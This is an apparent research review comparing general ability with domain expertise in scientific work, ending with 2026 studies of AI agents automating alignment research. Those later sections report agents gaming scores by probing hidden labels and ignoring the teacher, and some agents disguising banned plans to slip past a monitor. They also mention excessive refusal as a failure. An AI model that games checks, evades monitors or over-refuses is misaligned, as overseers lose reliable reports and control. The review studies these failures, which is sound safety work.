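Subject knowledge at the start of graduate school predicted research output about twice as well as general reasoning did. But the subject tests' correlation of 0.21 explains only about 4% of the variance, so both kinds of test are poor at identifying who will do good research. The subject scores may also partly reflect interest in the field. Graduate schools had already used the scores to decide whom to admit, so correcting for the narrow range of scores among admitted students is important, but the corrections are uncertain.

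The GRE results are consistent with the study of gifted children. Greater ability can still help among the most able people, even if other factors explain most of the differences between working scientists. Hallquist's claim that extra intelligence above a certain minimum helps less than expertise is also consistent with these findings, since he did not say that it stops helping.

### What the correlations cannot show

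The share of variance a factor explains depends on who is in the study, so these figures do not mean that performance is 10% ability, 16% knowledge and so on. All surgeons have been to medical school, so medical school explains none of the differences in skill between them, but no patient would want a surgeon who had skipped it, however intelligent. Workers in the job studies had likewise all learned at least part of the job, so the weak correlation between extra years of experience and performance does not show that someone could do the work with no experience.

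The same problem can make ability look less important than it is. Suppose ability explains a share *s* of the variance in performance in one study, and a second study uses people whose ability has a standard deviation *k* times as large. If each point of ability helps as much as before and nothing else changes, the new share is *sk*² / (1 − *s* + *sk*²). A share of 10% becomes about 31% if the standard deviation doubles, and about 74% if it becomes five times as large. AI systems may eventually differ in ability from people, and from one another, by much more than people differ among themselves. Low correlations in human studies are therefore not evidence that a large increase in ability would have little effect.

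They also aren't evidence that it would do a lot. The calculation assumes that each extra point of ability helps equally, even at levels far above anyone psychologists have tested. Ability might reach a limit that only knowledge or experiments can remove, or it might start to produce methods that no person would think of.

The military data come closest to showing how much experience a given gain in ability is worth. Hambrick and colleagues' equation predicts the performance score from ability and the logarithm of time served. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile on the ability test adds about 4.8 points, and ten times as much time served adds about 8.1 points, if the logarithm is to base 10. The gain in ability is then worth roughly a fourfold increase in experience, such as from one year to four. But the equation cannot describe someone with no experience, because the logarithm has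 no finite value at zero, and the ability scale stops at the 99th percentile. The data therefore cannot show whether much greater ability could make up for having no experience.

Ability and knowledge also combine differently in AI systems than in people. In people the two rise together, because those who reason well learn more from the same years of work. In one study, job knowledge and scores on the military ability test correlated at 0.46. A language model may have read far more of a field than any specialist and still lack most of its tacit knowledge. If ability helps people mainly by helping them learn the job, it might help such a model less, because the model has already absorbed much of what is written down. But it might help more if the model knows the relevant facts and fails to combine them. No one in the human studies had this profile, so the correlations in those studies don't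 show which is more likely.

Finally, most of these people were learning things that others already knew. An army cook can learn from experienced cooks, and a chess player can study the games of masters. Quick learning helps less with alignment problems that nobody has solved. The studies of scientists are closer to this case, but they count papers, citations and patents and do not record what a scientist knew about a problem before solving it.

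## Newcomers and specialists in scientific breakthroughs

Researchers who change fields offer a closer test, because their earlier publications show what they worked on before. If general ability is enough, an able newcomer should soon do as well as the specialists. Hanson's physicists gave up on other fields within an hour, which suggests otherwise, but Wentworth expects physicists to do better on alignment than the people already working on it.

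### The cost of moving

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill et al., 2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work in millions of papers and patents. It compared how often a new paper cites each journal with how often its author cited each journal before. The size of the move, called the pivot, is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two sets of citation counts. A pivot of 0 means that the author cites the same journals in the same proportions, and a pivot of 1 means that none of the journals are the same. For example, if a chemist used to cite two chemistry journals equally often and now cites one of them and a biology journal equally often, the pivot is 0.5.

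About 7% of the papers that stayed closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5%, compared with only about 2% of those that moved furthest from it. This gap appeared in nearly every field and has grown over five decades.

Researchers who change direction may differ from those who stay, for instance because their old work was going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied researchers whom outside events had pushed away from old topics or pulled toward new ones, including those who turned to COVID-19 in 2020. Papers on the pandemic attracted many citations, but fewer when their authors had previously worked on more distant topics. The penalty also held across career stages and funding levels, so lost reputation or lost grants cannot fully explain it.

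In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of the working paper praised the data but thought the study had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards could explain the pivot penalty. This seems the most important doubt, because if the benefits of a pivot appear only after several papers, judging each paper separately will make the pivot look worse than it was.

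*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies people who had little reputation to lose. Doctoral programs were less likely to admit applicants from another discipline, although a recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage. That suggests the committees cared about connections as well as knowledge. But the newcomers who enrolled were less likely than their classmates to graduate, and no more likely to have exceptional publication or citation records. If the committees had held newcomers to a higher standard, those admitted should have done better than their classmates. These results also count against the idea that newcomers fail more often but make up for it with a few spectacular successes.

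*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2005) gives a reason why moving to a new field might be getting harder. As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier. Jones, an economist, argues that people respond by specializing more narrowly, which makes each of them less capable alone and more dependent on teams. He derived six predictions from a formal model, and data on individual inventors agreed with all of them. The model would also explain why doctorates have become longer and why academics collaborate more. His argument would lead us to expect a growing penalty for moving, but he also worked on the pivot study, so the two are not entirely independent.

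New theories can also make old knowledge unnecessary, but at most for later students. A reply to the forum post *against the burden of knowledge* objects that physicists still study Newton, and that anyone who develops a new model has to master the old one to explain why the new one is better.

The burden of knowledge that Jones describes is mostly the time people need to learn what is already known. An AI system trained on the literature avoids much of this burden, at least for knowledge that people have written down.

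### Problems that insiders could not solve

The website InnoCentive let companies post research problems and offer a cash prize, about $30,000 on average, for a solution. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 of these problems, which came from 26 companies and went out to as many as 80,000 scientists. The companies had already failed to solve most of them, in some cases after several years of work. The companies judged the entries without knowing who wrote them and declared 49 problems solved.

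Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants how far the problem lay from their own expertise, on a scale from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). 320 people, including 39 winners, gave complete answers. Each step away from the entrant's field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%, after corrections for who chose to enter. This is weak evidence of a small effect. The uncorrected correlation between distance and winning was only 0.09, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. The average distance was 2.9, so the typical entrant was working on a problem fairly close to their own field.

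The winners had considerable expertise. About two-thirds of the entrants had a PhD, and winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the others. Nearly three-quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. Entrants who listed fewer scientific interests were, if anything, slightly more likely to win, which suggests that the best outsiders were specialists in other fields.

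One company could not work out what an unexpected pathology meant for the toxicity of a product it was studying, even after consulting specialists inside and outside the firm. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem using methods common in her field. In another case, four people won prizes for different ways to deliver a food-grade polymer, each using an approach familiar from their own work. They were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness, an expert on delivering drugs through the skin and an industrial scientist.

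The contest also favored outsiders by leaving out most of the problems that insiders could solve. Suppose a company's chemists solve 90 of 100 problems and post the other ten. If outsiders solve three of those, they have done something the chemists could not, but the chemists have still solved 30 times as many problems.

Outsiders also chose which problems to attempt. On average, about 240 people read each full problem statement and ten submitted a solution. Someone from a distant field who saw no connection with their own work would not have entered. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that success would fall at greater distances from the solver's own field, and that their data cover only the range where it rises.

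They found a larger advantage for women, whom they treated as social outsiders because the scientific establishment has often excluded them. Women may have brought different approaches, but they were also less likely to enter, so perhaps only those with a strong solution did. This could also explain the success of people from distant fields. The results would then show that having the right skill for a problem matters, rather than that ignorance of the field helps.

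### After a star dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to biomedical subfields after the early deaths of 452 eminent scientists, comparing each subfield with similar ones whose eminent scientists were still alive. An algorithm defined the subfields by grouping papers on the same subject, without using data on citations or collaborations.

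After a star scientist died, their former collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and the increase was concentrated in papers that later became highly cited.

| How often other scientists eventually cited the paper | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| top 1% | +38% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
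| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | +3% |
| 25th to 50th percentile | +1% |
| bottom quarter | −3% |

The changes in the bottom three rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its main questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere. Only papers that cited nothing from within the subfield became more common. This is weaker evidence than it seems that newcomers can do without a field's own literature, because the subfields were tiny. They averaged about 77 papers at the time of the death, so a newcomer to one could have spent decades on closely related biology. Only about 1% of the papers were by scientists publishing for the first time.

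The newcomers presumably knew enough to do similar work earlier, so something else had kept them out. Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review federal grant applications, and only three had edited journals, so few could have blocked rivals directly. Entry was greatest where the star had been most eminent, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Expertise can therefore hold a field back when everyone defers to the same expert, much as shared assumptions can mislead a group of reviewers.

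The study is consistent with the pivot penalty. The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done in other subfields. Azoulay and colleagues do not show that the new papers had more impact than the work they replaced.

### Taking a skill to a new problem

Hill and colleagues' finding that large moves usually reduce impact conflicts most sharply with work by the sociologist James Evans and Feng Shi, in which outsiders produce many of the surprising successes. *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) used tens of millions of papers and patents to model which keywords appear together and which journals are cited together. Papers with combinations that the model rated as improbable were more likely to be among the 10% most cited. An earlier version, *Science and Technology Advance through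 Surprise* (Shi and Evans, 2019), reports that most of these breakthroughs happen when researchers unexpectedly solve a problem in a distant field.

Part of the answer is that the two teams measure different things. A physicist who applies statistical physics to a problem about genes may cite nearly the same journals as before. Hill and colleagues would then record a small pivot, even though biologists might find the paper very surprising. The crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem was likewise new to the problem but an expert in the method.

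The two findings can also both be true for a statistical reason. Suppose specialists make 10,000 attempts and 5% become highly cited, which is 500 papers, ten of them surprising. Outsiders make 1,000 attempts and only 2% become highly cited, but all 20 of those papers are surprising. Outsiders then produce two-thirds of the surprising successes, even though each of their attempts is less than half as likely to succeed. Someone choosing whom to hire needs to know that success rate, which is hard to learn from famous breakthroughs because they are mostly successes.

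*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, an analysis of 17.9 million papers, suggests why an idea from outside a field is seldom enough on its own. The papers with the highest impact mostly combined earlier work in very conventional ways but added a few unusual combinations, and papers of this type were twice as likely to be highly cited. Hill and colleagues found that researchers who made large pivots drew less on established combinations of knowledge, so their work may have included unusual combinations without enough conventional ones.

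Different people on a team can supply the two parts, which is one way around the burden of knowledge that Jones describes. A language model has read widely enough to supply both itself, but it has to notice that a method from one field fits a problem in another. InnoCentive announced each problem to thousands of scientists and the few who saw a connection came forward, so nobody had to notice it in advance.

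### Early breadth and later success

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth, Hambrick and Macnamara, 2025) reviews the careers of 34,839 top performers, including Nobel laureates in the sciences, Olympic champions, leading chess players and famous composers. In earlier work, Hambrick and Macnamara measured how far ability and practice explain performance.

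Among young people and performers below the top level, those who practice their own discipline more usually do better. But world-class performers had practiced their main discipline less than people who peaked just below them, had spent more of their early years on other disciplines, and had improved more slowly at first. Most Nobel laureates and other top achievers were behind many of their peers early on.

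Güllich and colleagues also report that top young performers and top adult performers are nearly 90% different people. Even so, successful young athletes are far more likely than ordinary young athletes to reach international level as adults. Among those who competed internationally as juniors, 18% later did so as adults, and 28% of the international adults had done so as juniors. If 100 people managed both, there were about 556 successful juniors and 357 successful adults, or 813 different people, of whom only 12% appear in both groups.

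The same measure, the percentage of people who are in only one of two groups, can make general ability look useless. According to the review, the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners are 99% different people. But the second group is five times larger, so the figure would still be 80% if all of those children became top earners. Income is also a poor measure of research ability.

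The evidence about breadth is more relevant to alignment, but it does not support newcomers, because laureates who explored several disciplines when young had usually spent many years in one by the time they won the prize. Güllich and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why breadth helps. Sampling several disciplines may help people find the one that suits them, varied experience may make them better at learning, and avoiding early specialization may reduce the risk of burnout or injury. Only the explanation about learning has an obvious equivalent for an AI system. The studies are observational, so the most able people may simply have had more freedom to try other things.

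### Forecasters against experts

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison of general judgment with field knowledge, because both groups answer the same questions and their answers can be checked against events. In the best-known result, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, were about 30% more accurate than the intelligence analysts. Sotala's example of general reasoning beating specialists is based on this result.

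Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin argue in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that the evidence for top forecasters outperforming domain experts is weaker than people often claim. The analysts traded predictions on an internal market, while the tournament's researchers combined the forecasters' individual estimates using a formula that gave more weight to people with good records and moved the average closer to 0% or 100%. The two groups therefore differed in method as well as in judgment.

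The method used to combine forecasts can change a group's accuracy a good deal. Forecasting researchers often score a prediction by its squared error, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Suppose a group forecasts 70% for many events, and 85% of them happen. Its average error is 0.15. Moving every forecast to 85% lowers the error to 0.1275, a 15% improvement, although nobody in the group has learned anything new. An adjustment like this could account for a large part of a 30% lead.

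In a later tournament, held in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate about risks to humanity, along with many shorter-term questions. On the short-term questions settled by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. An AI system won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but the experts' median forecast was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035.

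The forecasters matched the experts without having their training, which gives some support to Habryka's view that general ability carries over to new subjects. But they could look up what the experts had written, and they answered questions that someone else had chosen and worded precisely, so they did not have to decide what was worth asking.

### When newcomers do well

These studies only partly support the idea that outsiders succeed when a problem is clear and its answers can be tested. The InnoCentive results fit, but every problem in the contest was of this kind, so they can't show that outsiders do worse on vague ones. The scientists who entered a subfield after a star's death fit less well. They worked on established questions, but nobody had written them a problem statement, and other scientists judged their answers in the usual slow way. Forecasting questions are exceptionally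 clear, yet general forecasters only matched the experts. Hill and colleagues did not sort papers by how clearly the question was posed, so their results don't show whether the disadvantage of moving to a new field is much smaller for well-posed problems.

It seems to matter at least as much whether newcomers bring a developed skill that the field lacks. Clear criteria then let outsiders see that their skill applies and let insiders recognize a good answer from an unfamiliar source. Even with clear criteria, newcomers still need expertise, though it can be in another field.

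Famous cases can make outsiders seem to succeed more often than they do. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, insisted that only astronomical methods could work. John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, solved the problem with a clock. People remember Harrison because he succeeded, but the prize drew a huge number of other proposals. In InnoCentive's records, which include the failures, companies gave prizes to fewer than 5% of submissions. Harrison was an outsider only to astronomy. He knew a great deal about clocks, and his design showed a new understanding of materials and mechanics.

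Yudkowsky's doubts about recruiting geniuses from other fields therefore apply most strongly to the parts of alignment that nobody has defined well. A physicist or an AI system with a broad stock of methods has a better chance on a problem such as eliciting latent knowledge, which researchers have stated fairly precisely and where a single counterexample can defeat a proposal. Harrison's solution was even easier to judge, because Parliament had specified how accurate it had to be and an ocean voyage could test a clock. Even so, the board argued with him for years about whether he had earned the prize.

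## AI systems on alignment problems with a measurable goal

In 2026, researchers working with Anthropic ran two experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems that, like those on InnoCentive, had a clear test of success. The agents had no professional experience in the field, but they had read a lot of its literature and could try far more ideas than a person.

### Weak teachers and strong students

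People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Weak-to-strong supervision is a small-scale version of this problem, in which a weak language model takes the place of the human supervisors. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for the best way to train a strong "student" model using only labels from a weak "teacher" about an eighth of its size. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies.

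The score is the share of the gap between teacher and student that a method recovers. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If the student is right 65% of the time when trained on the teacher's labels instead, the method has recovered 5 of the 20 percentage points, which gives a score of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared findings and code. The comparison favors the agents, which worked a total of 800 hours. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would work about 112 hours. The researchers were also tuning existing methods rather than looking for new ones.

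One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.78, shows how a strong student model can outperform its teacher. The student already favors one answer to each question before this training. The method estimates how often the teacher is wrong on questions of that kind, then combines the teacher's label with the student's initial probabilities. If the student gives answer A an 80% chance, and a teacher that is right 60% of the time chooses B, then by Bayes's rule the chance that A is correct is 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the student's training favors A.

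Wen and colleagues then tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The model's leanings on the new data were too weak to correct the teacher's mistakes. If the student in the example had given A only a 52% chance, the same calculation would give 42%, and the student would mostly have copied the teacher's mistake. The researchers tried only one simple way of measuring the leanings, so a better one might have made the method work.

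The agents' two highest-scoring methods transferred better to other tasks, though not reliably. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, still twice the human score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

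The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. Others worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they knew had used such tricks. This supports the third position, that checking is the main limit, even for a problem with a numerical score.

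In the experiment, neither the experienced researchers nor Claude judged well in advance which ideas would work. The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the experiments began, the agents did much worse than when they developed ideas as they went, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Anthropic suggests that the volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. That is plausible here because each idea was scored quickly, and Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

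### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 study covers problems closer to those developers face. Its agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models.

Four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods, with enough detail to reproduce each one. Five separate research agents then worked in parallel on one failure at a time. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. A monitoring model checked that the code matched the paper and broke no rules, such as those against using test questions as training data or copying answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), and a separate program scored it. A run lasted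 up to 48 hours and usually produced 150 to 220 methods.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If a method brings no improvement on just one benchmark, its overall score is zero. The rule favors methods that work on every benchmark.

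The table gives the agents' best result for each of the ten failures. For the seven that experienced researchers covered, it also gives Chen and colleagues' comparison with the researchers' ideas.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Agents' best method | Best human idea | Hours until the agents passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the real goal | 96% | 0% | 0.0 |
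| deception | says things it knows are false when pressured | 82% | 51% | 9.7 |
| prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 2% | 2.8 |
| jailbreaks | helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% | 14.5 |
| social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% | 6.7 |
| privacy violation | reveals personal information where it should not | 57% | none submitted | |
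| power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23%, but disqualified | 3.5 |
| hallucination | makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | none submitted | |
| concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | none submitted | |
| sycophancy | gives in to a user's false belief | 26% | 12% | 7.4 |

A model could do well on these benchmarks without behaving better in general, so each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, which tested the same weakness in a different setting. For prompt injection, the agents' benchmarks used text prompts, while the held-out one had the model use software tools. For every failure, the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI system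 invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior from another.

The audits suggest that much of the later progress was less useful than it looked. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. For deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1, respectively. In both cases, the mid-ranked method achieved nearly all the improvement in behavior. The researchers audited only four methods for each failure, so this pattern could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat the top scores in the ranking as a direct measure of safety.

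*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* originally had the word "reliably" in its title. The latest version says that the methods "largely" preserve general capability; the first version did not include "largely". That qualification matters because the winning methods made models worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the failures. A check meant to reject methods that damaged capability could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

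### The comparison with experienced researchers

The human ideas came from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They earned $150 an hour, submitted 30 ideas and could spend up to eight hours on each. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long, at about $4 an hour each, cost roughly $130 in model fees, plus the cost of the GPUs.

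But the researchers never saw results from their proposals. The study's team implemented each one, and nobody adjusted it afterwards. The scoring rule especially disadvantages untested proposals, because the score is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. An agent whose first attempt scored zero could find the cause and try again. The only human idea for power seeking closed 23% of the gap but failed the capability check. Its inventor might have fixed that with a second attempt.

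The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If 150 methods all had a true score of 40%, and measurement errors had a standard deviation of five points, the best would appear to score about 53%. Luck of this size could matter for sycophancy, where the agents lead by 14 points. It can't plausibly explain the results for jailbreaks, where the agents' best method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them, and they do not treat the results as a direct contest.

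A second experiment let the agents improve on the human ideas. The researchers started 30 new runs, each from one of the human proposals. The agents had to implement the proposal faithfully and then develop it, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Another 30 runs on the same failures started without a proposal. The two groups ended with similar scores. This is a fairer test of what an experienced researcher's guidance adds, and it showed no benefit, although both groups could still draw on the survey of mostly human research.

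The reason may be that the agents would have had similar ideas anyway. For deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both center on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. Both also include examples to stop the model from contradicting users by reflex. The agents' version pairs true and false statements that are otherwise identical, so the model has to respond to whether a statement is true.

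On jailbreaks, the researchers also tried giving each of the five agents a different human idea. These teams began with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and they finished no higher than teams without human ideas. This seems to contradict the April experiment, in which nine agents with different starting points did much better than nine without. However, the April researchers reported one team of each kind, while the August study had seven, so the later result is probably more reliable for jailbreaks. Agents working on weak-to-strong supervision may also have had less of an established solution to settle on.

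### Expertise in the benchmarks and the survey

People supplied a lot of expertise before the agents started work. For every candidate benchmark, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that the labels were correct and that the test provoked the intended behavior. They also decided to use several benchmarks for each failure, which turned out to be crucial.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a team of agents tried to improve a model's score on a single prompt injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that the agents had not seen, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made the model worse on one of them. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks each raised the score on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. The invented sycophancy expert knew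 to collect several tests before training anything, but in this study people made that choice for the agents.

The researchers also anticipated that a model can look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. In a week-long experiment, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior together in a model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The best acceptable version scored 22, while the highest-scoring rejected one scored 48. Of 73 rejections, 69 were at least partly for excessive refusal. Without that rule, the agents would have delivered a much less helpful model with more than twice the score. An agent could have learned about this problem from the literature, but in this experiment people wrote the rule.

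Another experiment, on sycophancy, tested whether the agents needed the survey of earlier research. Each row shows the best score among the first 150 methods in a single run.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| survey, internet and one another's results | 23.3% |
| survey and one another's results, but no internet | 29.4% |
| one another's results, but no survey or internet | 20.7% |
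| survey and internet, but not one another's results | 17.1% |

Among agents without internet access, removing the survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. This suggests that written knowledge of the field helped, but the evidence is weak. Agents with both the survey and internet access scored lower than agents with the survey alone, which is hard to explain. Scores also varied more between repeated runs of the same setup than between the different setups in the table. Agents without the survey could still use what they had learned about sycophancy in training, so even a reliable result would show only the effect of extra reading.

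The methods are better evidence that the agents relied on published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, a standard technique that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents mostly adapted and combined known techniques, and sometimes switched to another technique when it worked better.

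Many attempts did not make up for lacking the right technique. In one sycophancy run, the researchers let the agents use any training data they could build but only the most basic training method, in which the model imitates example answers. The run produced more methods than any other in the comparison but came last, closing at most 4.5% of the gap. When the researchers allowed one further technique, which penalizes a model for drifting away from the answers of a frozen copy of itself, the best score rose to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. This was one failure, with one run of each kind, but it shows a limit to how far volume can replace knowledge, because more attempts do not help if the good methods are outside the range the agents are searching.

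The agents broke the rules in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these cases were harmless: the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a banned plan to get it past the monitor. None of the winning methods came from cheating. However, the researchers note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

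### Training a stronger model

Most of the August experiments used a strong model to improve much weaker ones. In the handover, AI systems would have to work on models at least as capable as themselves. As a first attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general capability, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early Opus 4.8 scores 158.

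The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its products. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of the gap. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, while some published methods have used hundreds of thousands.

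The experiment shows that a slightly less capable model can make large, measurable improvements to a stronger one when people have already defined what to improve. It does not show that Sonnet 5 did nine-tenths of Anthropic's alignment work, because Sonnet 5 optimized its solutions against the same kind of audit that produced the final score, whereas Anthropic's training presumably had to deal with many problems the audit does not cover. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

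The researchers' list of possible failures includes misbehavior that has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to study, so agents have nothing to optimize. Some failures may also appear only when a model works on a task for days, so an agent could test far fewer ideas than it can with 30-minute experiments. Alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities that are easier to measure.

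### Choosing experiments without writing the code

In both Anthropic studies, the agents' success could have come from good judgment, fast programming or a large number of attempts. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates judgment from programming, but its benchmark measures only experimental taste, not the choice of problem.

TasteVal has eight tasks from AI research, such as selecting data to train a language model or making a model resist adversarial prompts. The person or AI system under test plays the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second AI system, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so differences in programming skill should not affect the comparison. The Coder must not offer advice or fill in important details the Researcher left out, and monitoring models check that neither side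 does the other's job. Each Researcher gets 40 hours of computing on one GPU and can run only one experiment at a time.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40 ÷ 20, or 2. A multiplier of 2 from better taste has the same effect as hardware that is twice as fast. Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score.

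Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with research experience related to the tasks, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the task's field, and at least two attempted each task. The best expert attempt on each task set the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. The estimate is also partly indirect, since Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with the slightly older Opus 5.0 and then convert the results. The next two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had multipliers of 1.7 and 1.6, but their intervals include 1, so these models may be no better than the experts.

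Opus 5.5 had a much smaller lead in the quality of its final results. On a scale where the starting solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, it averaged 1.14. Small improvements late in a run can take many hours, so a researcher who is only slightly better can save a lot of computing time.

The comparison favored the experts in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the best expert on each task with a model's average over six runs, whereas the August study used the agents' best result. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The model also proposed fewer experiments, about 24 per run compared with about 49 for the best experts. Experiments differ in size, and models may pack more into each one, but the experts and models all had the same computing budget. Anthropic's suggestion that volume can make up for taste therefore does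 not explain the model's win.

### Whether the taste comes from reasoning

TasteVal also offers some evidence about where experimental taste comes from. Among models released since December 2025, the multiplier has doubled every three months and is closely correlated with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first position predicts this if taste is largely general ability. But, as with the general factor in benchmark scores, the two could also rise together only because newer models were trained better.

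Changing how much a single model thinks is a better test, because its stored knowledge stays the same. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 at several levels of reasoning effort. Its multiplier was 0.58 at the low setting and 0.97 at the medium one, and rose further with more reasoning. In the most demanding version, the model had to keep thinking while it waited for results. It often predicted an experiment's outcome and wrote down what would make it stop the experiment early, habits that people might associate with long experience. It also searched the literature much more widely, so not all of the extra effort went into reasoning. Even so, the result suggests that a model can gain a good deal of experimental taste from reasoning.

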